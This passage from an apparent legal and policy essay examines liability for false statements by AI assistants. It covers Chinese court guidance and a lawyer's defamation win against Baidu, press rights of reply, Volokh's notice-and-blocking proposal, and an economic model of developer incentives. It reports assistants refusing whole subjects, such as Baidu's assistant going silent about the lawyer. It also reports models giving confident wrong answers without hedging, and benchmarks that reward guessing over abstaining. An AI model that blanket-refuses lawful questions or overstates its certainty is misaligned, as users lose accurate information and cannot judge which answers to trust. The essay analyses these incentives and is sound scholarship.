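Baidu did not send the apology within the ten days the court had set, and Li had to ask for enforcement to get it. By 22 September 2026, Baidu's assistant had stopped answering questions about him. NetEase's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026) describes how, when a reporter asked who Li was, the assistant replied that it had found nothing directly relevant, although it could answer questions about other lawyers. Li objects that this also affects everyone who shares his name, and says he may sue again. His complaint resembles Turley's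 about ChatGPT. Although Li won in court, a potential client still cannot learn from the assistant that he has no criminal record.

### The Supreme People's Court and notice

On 7 September 2026, China's highest court published 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. China still has no dedicated AI law, so the guidance applies existing legislation, mainly the Civil Code. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) reports that liability requires fault unless a law provides otherwise. If an assistant's output violates a person's reputation or privacy, and the developer fails to act promptly after that person notifies it, the developer is liable for the resulting harm.

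Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained this rule in CCTV News' *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026). Developers cannot foresee what users will type or review every answer in advance, but they can act once someone reports a specific problem. Users who deliberately trick an assistant into producing something harmful are also liable. That would matter in a dispute like Starbuck's, where Google alleges such misuse.

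The guidance adapts a Civil Code rule written for websites that carry other people's posts. Six months earlier, Cheng had argued against this. In his view, an AI system's answer is the developers' own act because they choose the training data, the algorithms and the model, so they should not be able to wait for a complaint before taking responsibility. He would still hold them liable only if they were at fault, judged by the technology available at the time.

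The two positions would lead to different results for a first error. Suppose a developer could cheaply have stopped its assistant from attaching photographs to criminal judgments, but did nothing until somebody complained. Cheng would allow a claim for the harm done before the complaint. Under the guidance, a developer is liable if it ignores a notice, but earlier liability isn't ruled out, so a court might also allow the claim under the general fault rule. Zhou's explanation suggests that this would be uncommon. Baidu has applied for a retrial of Li's case, which could let a court clarify the point, although Li complained before the false answer appeared.

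People can also ask for a quick injunction if waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair. The main example in Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) is a victim of a sexual deepfake, but the rule covers other violations of personal rights. Judges can issue the order against the AI company. American courts would rarely grant such an order before a libel trial.

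The guidance helps people whom an assistant defames. It would not have helped Liang, because a false claim about a campus doesn't violate anyone's personal rights. It also requires developers to stop generating the false claim but not to replace it with a true one, so Baidu's silence about Li would seem to comply.

### When "accurate" means approved

Article 4 of the interim measures has five paragraphs, and the one on accuracy is the last. The first requires AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, along with "fake and harmful information". An accurate report of a protest could break this rule, while a false official denial of the protest probably would not. If the report did break the rule, Article 14 would require the developer to remove it and train the model not to produce it again.

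The Hangzhou ruling shows that developers have a stricter duty over prohibited content than over ordinary accuracy. For accuracy, they only have to make a reasonable effort. Cheng explains in a comment published with Song and Wu's report that a developer is at fault as soon as its service generates prohibited content. Gowling WLG, a law firm, summarises the approach as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy." A Chinese developer therefore faces more legal risk if its service makes a true but prohibited statement than if it makes an ordinary factual error, such as inventing a college campus.

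Developers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical document from February 2024 called for testing a model on at least 500 questions it should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. The document also called for 500 questions on subjects including China's political system and history, of which the model could refuse no more than 5%. Developers therefore could not rely on refusals for those subjects and needed answers that officials would accept. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on the same subject from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025.

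According to King & Wood Mallesons, the Hangzhou court counted the company's completed security filings as evidence that it had taken care over accuracy. The filings are poor evidence of this, since a model can pass a test of political caution and still give false information about colleges in Yunnan.

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The center belongs to a rival government, and developers have since released newer models. The comparison also can't separate the effect of China's rules from that of training on Chinese text, much of which the state had already censored.

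The danger is greatest with current events, when officials may be wrong or have something to hide. On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about patients with an illness like SARS. Police made him sign a statement that he had spread false information, and withdrew the reprimand only after he died of Covid-19. If an AI assistant had answered questions about Wuhan in January 2020, a complaint under rules like these could have led its developer to remove Li's warning from its answers as a false rumour.

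Police still punish people for spreading rumours. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes 14 cases that police publicised in August 2026. Several involved faked videos of car crashes, which most countries would also regard as harmful. But most of the people in these cases received administrative penalties, which police can impose without a trial, so the officials who decided that a statement was false also chose the punishment.

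A country could adopt the complaints channel and the duty to fix the model without the political content rules. Li Xiaoliang's case suggests that the channel and the duty can work in a private dispute, since two courts examined the evidence and ruled against one of China's largest technology companies. The bigger obstacle to copying the Chinese measures is that they let people complain that an answer is unlawful but provide no procedure for showing that a removed answer was true.

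## Right of reply and correction schemes: from newspapers to assistants

Under China's measures, somebody has to decide that an answer is unlawful before the developer must change it. The right of reply in European press law mostly avoids this decision. It requires a newspaper to publish the subject's own account of a disputed fact, whether or not the report was wrong. The report remains available, so readers can compare the two. This is hard to do with an assistant, which has no shared page on which to print a reply.

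### Replies in print

| Rule | Who may demand it | Deadline for the demand | Where the text appears | Must the complainant prove falsity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German newspapers (Brandenburg) | The person or body a factual claim concerns | Three months after publication | Next issue, same section and type | No |
| German journalistic websites | The same | Six weeks after the text comes down, and at most three months after it went up | Linked directly to the claim | No |
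| French newspapers | Anyone named or identifiable | Three months after publication | Same place and type | No |
| US Uniform Correction Act | Anyone suing for defamation | 90 days after learning of the statement, to keep full damages | Wherever it is likely to reach much the same audience | Not to make the request, but yes to win the lawsuit |

Each German state has its own press law. Under Brandenburg's *Pressegesetz des Landes Brandenburg* (1993), the complainant must sign the reply and keep it to facts, and the newspaper must print it uncut and free of charge. If the paper refuses, a court can order publication in fast proceedings, with no full trial afterwards. German courts reject replies that are obviously untrue.

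The right of reply doesn't depend on blame, so some common defences don't work against it. Fachjournalist's *Gegendarstellungen im Medienrecht* (2008), a guide for journalists, explains that a publication may have to publish a reply even if it only repeated someone else's claim, and that calling the claim doubtful or disclaiming responsibility does not help. Google and OpenAI have relied heavily on disclaimers and outside sources in defamation cases.

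In 2013 a German news magazine reported suspicions that a well-known television presenter had taken part in hidden advertising. His lawyer had answered the magazine's questions by telephone but forbidden it to use what he said. The presenter then demanded a reply. The magazine argued that granting one in these circumstances turned the right of reply into a punishment for unwelcome reporting. *1 BvR 840/15* (2018), a decision of Germany's constitutional court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), rejected this argument because people in the news usually cannot reach the same audience with their own version, and a brief mention in the original article does not make up for that. The magazine could also add a factual note to the reply and so have the last word.

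French law is broader because the press law of 1881 allows replies to opinions as well as facts. A daily newspaper has three days to print a reply, or 24 hours during an election period.

### Why the United States relies on retractions

*Medienfreiheit und politischer Prozeß* (Kübler, 1999) says that the German constitution obliges legislatures to provide an enforceable right of reply against newspapers, while the American constitution forbids them from doing so. In 1972 the *Miami Herald* published editorials against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature, and refused to print his replies. A 1913 Florida law entitled candidates to reply free of charge and with equal prominence. The US Supreme Court unanimously struck it down in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). The court reasoned that printing replies took space and money, so editors might avoid controversy to escape the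 obligation. It added that the law would be invalid even if replies cost nothing, because it interfered with editors' choice of what to print.

Two justices noted that the ruling did not address laws that let a plaintiff who has proved a defamatory falsehood demand a retraction. That distinction may matter for assistants. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, argues that the Constitution probably protects AI output much as it protects human writing, except for defamation. If so, Congress could not require an assistant to carry a company's reply merely because the company disputed an answer, but it might be able to require a correction after a court had found the answer false. Courts have not settled whether AI output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that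 the chatbot's output was speech.

Most American states encourage corrections by adjusting damages. In California, someone defamed by a newspaper must demand a correction within 20 days of learning about the statement. If they don't, or if the paper corrects it within three weeks, they can recover only for specific financial losses. The California statute covers news publications and broadcasters, so it probably does not protect OpenAI.

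The Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act, which a national body of state law commissioners proposed in 1993, covers anyone who publishes a defamatory statement. Under the act, a publisher that issues an adequate correction within 45 days of a request owes at most the plaintiff's provable economic loss. Only North Dakota, Texas and Washington have adopted versions of the act.

Under the act, an adequate correction must be reasonably likely to reach substantially the same audience as the original, a test that fits assistants well. If one person read a false answer in a private chat, a correction in the same chat would meet the test, but giving better answers to future users would not. The incentive to correct would vary by plaintiff. Starbuck's claim rests largely on fear and distress, so he would lose most of it if Google made such a correction. Wolf River would lose much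 less because it is claiming for cancelled contracts.

### Replies online

In December 2004 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, recommended extending the right of reply to online media. Its non-binding recommendation asks for a reply to have the same prominence as the disputed information, and for the two to be linked if the original stays in an electronic archive. But it covers only media that periodically publish "edited information", and nobody edits an assistant's answer before the user reads it.

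Germany's interstate media treaty, reproduced in Gesetze Bayern's *MStV*, similarly limits the right of reply online to services with journalistic and editorial content. A newspaper's chatbot might well qualify, but ChatGPT probably would not.

A claim over a ChatGPT answer looks more promising in France, where the online right of reply is not confined to journalism. It applies to "communication to the public online", which French law defines as digital data sent on individual request, other than private correspondence. An assistant's answer is sent on request, but OpenAI would presumably argue that a chat with one user is private correspondence. However, "correspondence" is an odd term for a conversation with a company's software.

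### A ferry company demands a reply

Suppose that on 3 November a newspaper wrongly reports that the maritime safety authority is investigating Brackwater Ferries, the company in the invented Tideswell case. An assistant reads the article and starts repeating the claim. Brackwater demands that both publish its reply, and the German online rules apply.

The newspaper has to link the reply directly to the article for as long as the article stays up, so anyone who finds the article next year will see Brackwater's account too. The assistant may also find the reply when it next retrieves the page, so an ordinary press law remedy could improve its answers without imposing any duty on the developer.

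The developer must first decide which of the assistant's answers should carry the reply. One user asks whether Brackwater is safe and reads about the investigation. Another asks for the best crossing, and the assistant recommends a competitor "given recent safety concerns". A third only wants the timetable. The first user should clearly see the reply, but the third would learn from it about an accusation they had never heard. The reply must therefore accompany answers that repeat the claim, rather than every answer that mentions the company. The second user's case is harder because the false report influenced the answer without appearing in it. Brackwater would probably have no right to a reply there, because the meaning of the disputed statement must be unambiguous, as the Federal Constitutional Court's *Statements containing legal terms only give rise to a limited right* (2018) explains.

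Suppose the developer fixes the answer on 10 November. Under German law, if a website has removed a claim, the reply must appear in a comparable place for as long as the claim did, which here would be seven days. But most people who ask about Brackwater during those seven days will never have seen the accusation. A radio station has the same difficulty, since it cannot attach a reply to a programme that listeners have already heard. Gesetze Bayern's *DLR-StV*, the treaty on the national broadcaster Deutschlandradio, requires the reply to go out in the same kind of programme at the same time of day. That works because many people listen regularly, but somebody planning one ferry trip may not ask about Brackwater again.

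The developer has an advantage over a radio station because many users' chats remain in their accounts. A saved chat is an assistant's closest equivalent to a newspaper page, and the false answer stays in it until the user deletes the chat. The developer could search the chats from 3 to 10 November for the claim, attach the reply to those that contain it, and alert the users. Brackwater would not need to learn who had asked.

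Such a search would make mistakes. If 1,000 chats mentioned Brackwater and 60 contained the claim, software that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would alert 54 users who had received the claim and about 19 who had not. That seems acceptable when the claim is about a ferry company, but less so if the alert repeated a sexual allegation to people who had never read it. The method also requires searching private conversations, and it cannot reach people who used the assistant without an account or saw the claim only in a screenshot.

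An assistant also creates a problem that newspapers don't, because users can ask it whether a reply is true. Under German law, a website's response to a reply must keep to facts and must not be linked directly to the reply. If a user asked the assistant whether Brackwater's reply was true, the law would have to let it answer, since refusing would be absurd, but the answer could easily undermine the reply.

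### Volokh's notice-and-blocking

Eugene Volokh made the best-known American proposal, which does not involve replies, in his 2023 paper *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. It sets out what a developer should have to do after a complaint about a story like one ChatGPT generated earlier that year, in March. According to CJR, a journalism magazine, that story said a man whom Volokh calls R.R. had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and it included an invented Reuters quotation.

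R.R. would point out that the quotation does not appear in the cited publication and that no record of a prosecution exists. An employee could check both with a search. The developer would then add the accusation to a table of forbidden assertions and filter new answers against it. A developer that failed to do this fairly promptly would be acting with actual malice, but one that took reasonable steps would not, even if a reworded version of the accusation got through.

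Volokh accepts that the filter would be imprecise, but developers already filter other kinds of output, so he wants them to prove that adequate filtering is impossible. He is less worried about users who deliberately evade the filter, because they would know not to trust the result.

This would be a real improvement for R.R., but its legal basis is less secure than it sounds. Volokh (2021), in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels*, found that American courts had not settled whether even a human writer commits defamation by leaving up an online statement after learning it is false. A developer is arguably in a worse position, because its assistant generates the accusation again for each user. China's highest court adopted a similar notice rule for assistants in September 2026.

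In *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh considers what may be the strongest argument for immunity, that an assistant gives users a helpful, tentative start on their research. That argument holds for a journalist who then checks the answer. But Wolf River says its customers cancelled after finding the supposed lawsuit on Google, so a tentative answer can do harm before anyone checks it.

The most serious objection to notice-and-blocking, which also applied to early online services, is that removing a true statement is safer than investigating a complaint about it. Volokh reduces this danger by exempting real disputes. He does not think a developer should have to investigate an accusation that its assistant accurately repeats from a credible source. The exemption protects journalism, but it would leave Brackwater without a remedy against the assistant, which had accurately repeated a newspaper's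 mistake. A right of reply would help Brackwater. Notice-and-blocking is better suited to inventions like the one about R.R., because there is no good reason to publish them beside a denial.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

Complaints cannot deal with errors that nobody notices. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) worry less about obvious hallucinations than about subtle inaccuracies, oversimplified answers and biased selections of facts, which they call "careless speech". They argue that its harm accumulates across society, much as pollution does. They searched EU law for a duty that would cover it and found only scattered ones, mainly in science, education and archives.

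"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" proposes a new duty on developers to minimise "careless speech". Developers would have to draw on diverse and representative sources, report publicly on how they align their models with the truth, and involve the public in decisions about contentious subjects, so that no single company or public body decides what is true.

The proposal's main strength is that it could cover Grok's false ballot deadlines, which gave no individual voter a defamation claim. Its definition of a breach is weaker. Because Wachter and colleagues define truthfulness largely by procedure, a developer might use varied sources, publish excellent reports and still falsely state that the authority is investigating Brackwater. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments have the same weakness. In 2024 Wachter and colleagues expected the act's duties not to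 bind companies like OpenAI, but the Commission has since applied them to ChatGPT's search function.

Using diverse sources can also be the wrong remedy for a simple factual error. If ten websites copy the newspaper's mistake and only the safety authority's page is right, most of a representative sample will repeat the mistake. Wachter and colleagues would presumably trust the authority, since they criticise models for treating frequent statements as true. But then someone has to rank the sources, which brings back part of the problem of who decides.

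In the United States, the duty would also face a constitutional obstacle. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and held that false statements do not lose constitutional protection merely because they are false. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, raised constitutional limits in comments to the Federal Trade Commission about treating AI errors as consumer deception. It added that market forces discipline developers whose systems repeatedly give false answers. That is plausible for errors users discover, such as a wrong train time. But a traveller who avoids Brackwater because of a false answer will probably never discover the error, and Brackwater is not the developer's customer.

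### Correction feeds and registers

News agencies already have a way to correct text that other companies have copied. When the Associated Press withdraws a story, it sends its customers a notice telling them to remove it. A correction feed would similarly notify the developers of assistants. If the newspaper corrected its report about Brackwater, the feed would identify the article and the changed claim, and the developer could update its index and find the saved chats that cited the article. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to software, already provides part of the technical groundwork because it includes a label for corrections.

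A feed can only pass on mistakes that publishers admit, so it would have done nothing for James Keene or the Munich publishers.

A correction register would cover those cases. Developers would record claims they had agreed were false, with the evidence, and other developers could consult the list. Keene would then not need to write to every company whose assistant might confuse him with a murderer. But a public register would also make the false accusations easy to find. Keeping it confidential would protect the people named in it but make errors harder for outsiders to find. A mistaken entry could also remove a true statement from every major assistant, so each developer should probably check the evidence itself before blocking anything.

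### False demands and vanished facts

People with something to hide would use these schemes too. In 2023 Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, reported on Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation-management company. One of its methods was to copy an unwelcome article, backdate the copy and complain that the original infringed the copy's copyright.

American copyright law at least gives the person who posted the material a chance to object and have it restored. It also makes people liable for knowingly false notices. Under notice-and-blocking, no one would be well placed to object, because the newspaper whose accurate report disappears from an assistant's answers may never hear about the complaint, and users cannot see what an answer leaves out.

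A correction scheme therefore needs to notify the source of a disputed claim. If Brackwater complains about a claim that came from a newspaper, the developer should tell the newspaper and give it a short time to respond. Complainants should have to sign their demands and face penalties for deliberate lies. Researchers should be able to inspect a log of blocked claims, with names removed where necessary. These safeguards cost money, which is a reason to reserve blocking for serious accusations and to handle minor errors, such as a wrong founding date, with an edit.

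Abuse of a right of reply does less damage, because a dishonest reply leaves the true report visible. But the developer must label the reply as the company's statement. Otherwise the assistant could treat a false denial as another source and repeat it as fact.

Even honest replies can distract from the story. In one Bavarian case, a man objected to a headline saying that prosecutors had issued a penal order (a criminal conviction without a trial) against him, pointing out that a court had issued it (Gesetze Bayern, 2023). He sent his demand for a reply on 8 November 2023. An appeal judgment, apparently in the same dispute, shows that a court ordered the reply on 1 December and that the appeal court overturned the order (Gesetze Bayern, 2024). Even this fast procedure took more than three weeks to produce an order, by which time most readers have moved on to other news.

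### When nobody knows yet

Now suppose the newspaper's report about Brackwater relies on an anonymous official. Brackwater denies the report, and the safety authority refuses to comment. Neither the developer nor a judge could tell that week who is right.

In December 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a request by two investment managers for Google to remove links to critical articles they said were inaccurate. The court held that people who make such requests must provide evidence of obvious inaccuracy, but do not need to obtain a court judgment first. The search engine operator does not have to investigate the facts itself. But if it learns of pending legal proceedings over an article's accuracy, it must add a warning about them to the search results.

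An assistant can present a report and its denial together better than a list of links can, because it writes the whole answer. It could state that the newspaper, citing an unnamed official, reported an investigation on 3 November, that Brackwater denies it, and that the authority has not commented. German courts would have less reason to order a reply to such an answer, because they normally don't order one when the subject's position has been reported neutrally. However, any company could get a denial placed beside an accurate report just by issuing one, so the developer should drop or qualify the denial once better evidence arrives, such as a statement from the authority.

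The dates matter as much as the denial. If the authority confirms on 20 November that it is investigating Brackwater, the developer can add that to the answer. If the developer had instead blocked the claim when Brackwater complained, users would have booked ferries for two weeks without knowing about a true report.

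## What each rule would lead developers to do

A rule meant to make assistants more accurate can make them less informative if withholding answers costs developers less than checking them. A simple economic model of liability helps predict which response to a rule will be cheapest for developers.

### When another dollar of care pays for itself

Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, sets out the standard model. A company spends on care until one more dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected payments. For the developer of an assistant, the yearly bill is

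$$x + n(x)\,q\,D$$

Here *x* is spending on accuracy, *n*(*x*) is the number of harmful false statements that remain, *q* is the chance that one of them leads to a successful claim, and *D* is the payment.

In an invented example, an assistant answers 100 million questions a year about named people and companies. Without precautions, 1,000 of the answers contain a serious falsehood, and each falsehood causes $20,000 of harm. A victim who wins a claim receives that amount. Each row of the table adds a precaution to the ones above it.

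| Precaution | Yearly cost | Falsehoods left | Cost plus all harm | Developer's bill if 1 in 100 victims wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1,000 | $20m | $0.2m |
| Check names and dates | $1m | 600 | $13m | $1.12m |
| Check claims against sources | $4m | 300 | $10m | $4.06m |
| Staff review of sensitive answers | $10m | 150 | $13m | $10.03m |

Source checks are worth their cost here, but staff review is not. If every victim won their claim, the developer would pay for all the harm and would choose source checks. If only one in 100 wins, doing nothing is by far the developer's cheapest choice.

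The one-in-100 assumption holds if a tenth of victims find out about the answer, a fifth of those sue and half of those win, and these figures are not especially pessimistic. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2024) asked in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* whether the false accusations and other harmful outputs that developers find in their own tests create a real legal risk, and found many obstacles to holding anyone liable in the United States.

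Shavell's solution is to divide the harm by the chance of liability, which here would make each award $2 million. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that punitive damages should ordinarily serve this purpose, and that courts give too much weight to how badly the defendant behaved and how rich it is. A judge seems very unlikely to award $2 million over a falsehood that one person read in a private chat.

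The developer can also cut its bill without making the assistant more accurate. A warning may lower *q*, a quick correction may lower *D*, and refusing to discuss named people prevents falsehoods about them but also withholds accurate information. Suppose the developer earns five cents per answer, or $5 million a year, and each answer is worth a dollar to the public. If every victim won damages regardless of fault, the developer would face a bill of $10 million even with the best precautions. It would stop answering, which would avoid the $10 million in costs but deprive the public of $100 million in value. Under a negligence rule that required only the source checks, the developer would spend $4 million and keep answering, but 300 victims would receive no damages.

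Negligence does better in this example because the developer earns so little of what its answers are worth. Bar-Gill and Hamdani's *Optimal Liability for Libel* (2002) analyses the same problem for newspapers, which cannot charge for the full value of a true story because rivals repeat it. Under full liability, a newspaper is too cautious about publishing but may still spend too little on verification. In their example, a newspaper gets a tip about a politician that is 70% likely to be true. Paying an investigator $20,000 instead of $10,000 raises the chance of publishing a true story from 61.6% to 65.8%. The extra $10,000 is worthwhile if the true story is worth more than about $238,000 to society, but the newspaper counts only its own share of that value.

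Bar-Gill and Hamdani prove that no single level of damages can lead to the right choice in both decisions. Where checking is worthwhile, they would set damages equal to the public benefit of a true story, a benefit that courts would find very hard to measure. Their more useful point for assistants is that checking also allows true statements that would otherwise be withheld. An assistant that can confirm that police cleared Nora Tideswell, the invented ferry treasurer, can say so instead of accusing her or refusing to discuss her.

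### Seven rules and the cheapest way to live with them

| Rule | Cheapest response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Fix errors that users notice | Neglects people who are not users |
| Fault, with disclaimers accepted | Print a general warning | Readers can't tell which answer is wrong |
| Liability after notice | Handle complaints fast, by blocking | True statements disappear |
| No-fault injunctions | Filter the prohibited claim | Little reason to prevent the first error |
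| Strict liability for damages | Ignore rare claims; check sources if claims are common; refuse or withdraw if payments exceed earnings | Depends heavily on how many victims sue |
| Regulatory risk duties | Test, document, link to official sites | Untested errors |
| Mandatory correction or reply | Carry the complainant's text unchecked, or avoid the subject | False denials |

Without liability, only market pressure gives a developer a reason to prevent errors. Shavell points out that customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which encourages its maker to improve it. That pressure does little to protect a company like Wolf River, because it was not the one using Google.

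If courts accept general disclaimers, developers can lower the expected cost of every error by adding one sentence under the text box. A more useful warning would mark the doubtful claim, but models do not yet do this reliably. In tests described in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time and answers without one 40.2%, so the absence of a hedge was little reassurance. When a question left out what it referred to, models noted the gap or stated their assumption in only 5.7% of the answers they attempted. An assistant could avoid many mix-ups between people who share a name by asking which person the user means. Courts could encourage developers to make models flag doubt and ambiguity by giving weight only to warnings that are specific to the answer.

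The Georgia court in *Walters* also relied on OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. A fault rule that counted those efforts but ignored the general disclaimer would lead developers to take whatever precautions courts recognise. Shavell identifies two problems with such rules. Developers who cannot predict what courts will require may take excessive care. Courts also struggle to judge how much research a company should have done, so a developer may adopt today's standard checks and do little to invent better ones. Strict liability gives developers a reason to do that research, provided that enough victims bring claims.

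If developers are liable only after notice, they pay nothing for the first false answer, so they would spend less on preventing errors and more on handling complaints. Suppose that investigating a complaint costs $300, blocking the claim costs $1, and wrongly rejecting a valid complaint costs $20,000. Even if the developer thinks only one complaint in 1,000 is valid, rejecting them all costs an average of $20 each, so blocking is cheaper. Investigating makes financial sense only if removing a true statement also costs the developer something. Grünecker's warning about overly restrictive moderation therefore applies most strongly to this rule, although courts can reduce the problem by requiring evidence with the complaint, as Volokh proposes.

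After an injunction granted without proof of fault, like the one in Munich, a developer must pay legal fees and prevent the claim from being repeated. The developer will filter out the prohibited claim, and may block the claimant's name altogether if the filter misses some versions of it. Because German courts punish only culpable breaches, relying on a precise filter is usually a reasonable risk.

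Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove what happened inside the company, but lawyers' fees would still absorb much of the money. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system as a whole spends at least a dollar on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. Making claims easier to bring also attracts weaker ones. *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (Kaplow 2011) models how a lower burden of proof deters useful conduct along with harmful conduct.

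Under regulatory duties, by contrast, the developer answers to an official who may never see a particular false answer. The cheapest way to satisfy the official is a documented test and a visible safeguard, such as a link to the election authority. That may be enough for polling dates, but it does little for Tideswell unless the official also tests the system on questions about obscure people.

The easiest way for a developer to comply with a duty to carry a reply is to attach the text without checking whether it is right. A duty to correct is more demanding because someone has to determine who is right. The developer could avoid both duties by having the system stop mentioning the subject, since an answer without the disputed claim needs neither a correction nor a reply. Only a duty to notify earlier readers would still apply.

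### What companies have actually done

Companies have often chosen narrow, cheap responses, as the model predicts. OpenAI blocked names, Baidu's assistant stopped answering questions about the lawyer who had sued, Microsoft turned off summaries for the questions that NPR had reported, and Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office reports that Google said Gemma's hallucinations were unavoidable and that withdrawing it was a sufficient remedy.

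These examples do not show that fear of lawsuits caused the responses. Apple suspended its news summaries and X sent voters to an official website without any court order, and bad publicity was probably enough to prompt both changes. The examples are also a biased sample, because a blocked name attracts more attention than a gradual improvement in a model's accuracy.

Refusals are a better test, and liability seems to have had surprisingly little influence on them. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions about false news claims in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same period, the share of responses that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard blames the change on web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to propaganda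 sites.

The end of refusals accounts for only about half of that rise. In 2024 the chatbots repeated falsehoods in 18 of every 69 answers they gave, or 26%. If they had also answered the questions they refused, with the same error rate, the overall rate would have been 26%, not 35%. In January 2026, NewsGuard's audit of eleven chatbots still found a rate above 28%. A developer worried mainly about liability would hardly have stopped refusing while its error rate was this high, so competition for users probably mattered more.

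The way developers test models also encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests; nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, so models learn to sound sure. Adding web search does not remove this incentive, since guessing still scores better than admitting that the search found nothing.

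Two older OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. On a test of short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues report, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never abstained. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 52%. Ranked by correct answers alone, o4-mini wins. But if a correct answer earns one point and an abstention none, the newer model comes out ahead once a wrong answer costs more than about 0.04 points:

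$$22 - 26c > 24 - 75c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c > \tfrac{2}{49} \approx 0.04$$

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state such penalties openly. If a wrong answer loses nine points, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Liability could have a similar effect on a developer by making wrong answers expensive, but an award of damages changes the model only if the developer changes what it rewards in training. The newer model's caution also shows that a developer may do this without losing a lawsuit. Users may dislike the result, because an assistant that declines half their questions is of little use to them.

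### What insurers are doing

Insurance could turn liability into a steady incentive to prevent errors. In Shavell's model, an insurer that can observe how careful companies are charges careful ones lower premiums, so preventing errors saves a company money even before anyone sues. If the insurer cannot observe care, full cover weakens this incentive, so insurers normally leave the company to bear part of the loss.

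Many insurers have instead started to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard insurance wording, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which often cover businesses against defamation claims. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the exclusions' definition of generative AI, which includes any trained system able to create "content or responses" and so would cover a local newspaper's chatbot. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) describes a still broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley, which calls it "absolute". The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG told Illinois regulators claims over generative AI would probably increase, and lists Wolf River's lawsuit among the cases insurers point to.

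Insurers' permission to exclude AI risks is weaker evidence of expensive errors than it seems. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* cautions that an insurer with permission to use an exclusion may not use it. Insurers also have little experience to base prices on. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which ordinary businesses that use AI barely appear. An insurer may exclude a risk because it can't estimate the cost, even if that cost is small.

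The exclusions mostly affect those ordinary businesses, and Google and OpenAI are rich enough to pay most claims themselves. A newspaper without cover might check its chatbot more carefully or switch it off. It might also not realise that it has no cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a divided market in which policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes. Specialist cover is more promising. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* mentions products from Munich Re and Armilla, a start-up that works with Lloyd's of London. An insurer that specialises in AI has good reason to test a chatbot before setting the premium, and Shavell expects insurance to preserve the incentive to take care when insurers do this.

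### Would liability silence true reports?

In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the US Supreme Court worried that fear of damages "dampens the vigor and limits the variety of public debate". The Free Speech Center applies this concern to AI assistants in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*. An AI developer cannot review every sentence in advance as a newspaper can, so it may have to make its assistant avoid whole subjects to be safe.

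Powerful people are the most likely to benefit from that caution. Suppose a minister with a documented bribery scandal is fifty times as likely to sue as Nora Tideswell. An error about the minister then costs the developer fifty times as much on average, so the developer will restrict answers about the minister first. Voters will lose true information about the bribes, and Tideswell will still be exposed to false accusations.

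Even a weak case from the minister could be expensive to defend. Goldman counted at least six lawyers from three firms on OpenAI's side in *Walters*, which OpenAI won. A developer facing such costs might drop an accurate report to avoid the lawsuit. In the United States, the actual malice rule makes many of these cases hard to win, but developers still have to pay to defend them.

The usual reply is that developers profit from being believed. *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) quotes Volokh, who notes that OpenAI advertised its model as outperforming 90% of human test-takers. The company can hardly tell a court that the output is "all just Jabberwocky". If people pay for an assistant because they trust its answers, checking accusations is an ordinary cost of the product.

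The Volokh Conspiracy compares this with driverless cars, whose makers pay for defective designs even though the payments may slow innovation. It also gives the counterargument that physical injury is more serious than injury to reputation, so the law might limit negligent-design liability to physical harm and property damage. That distinction is too blunt for people like Wolf River's owners, who say a false sentence cost them millions. The comparison with cars is also incomplete, because withdrawing a dangerous car does not usually deprive voters of information about a minister.

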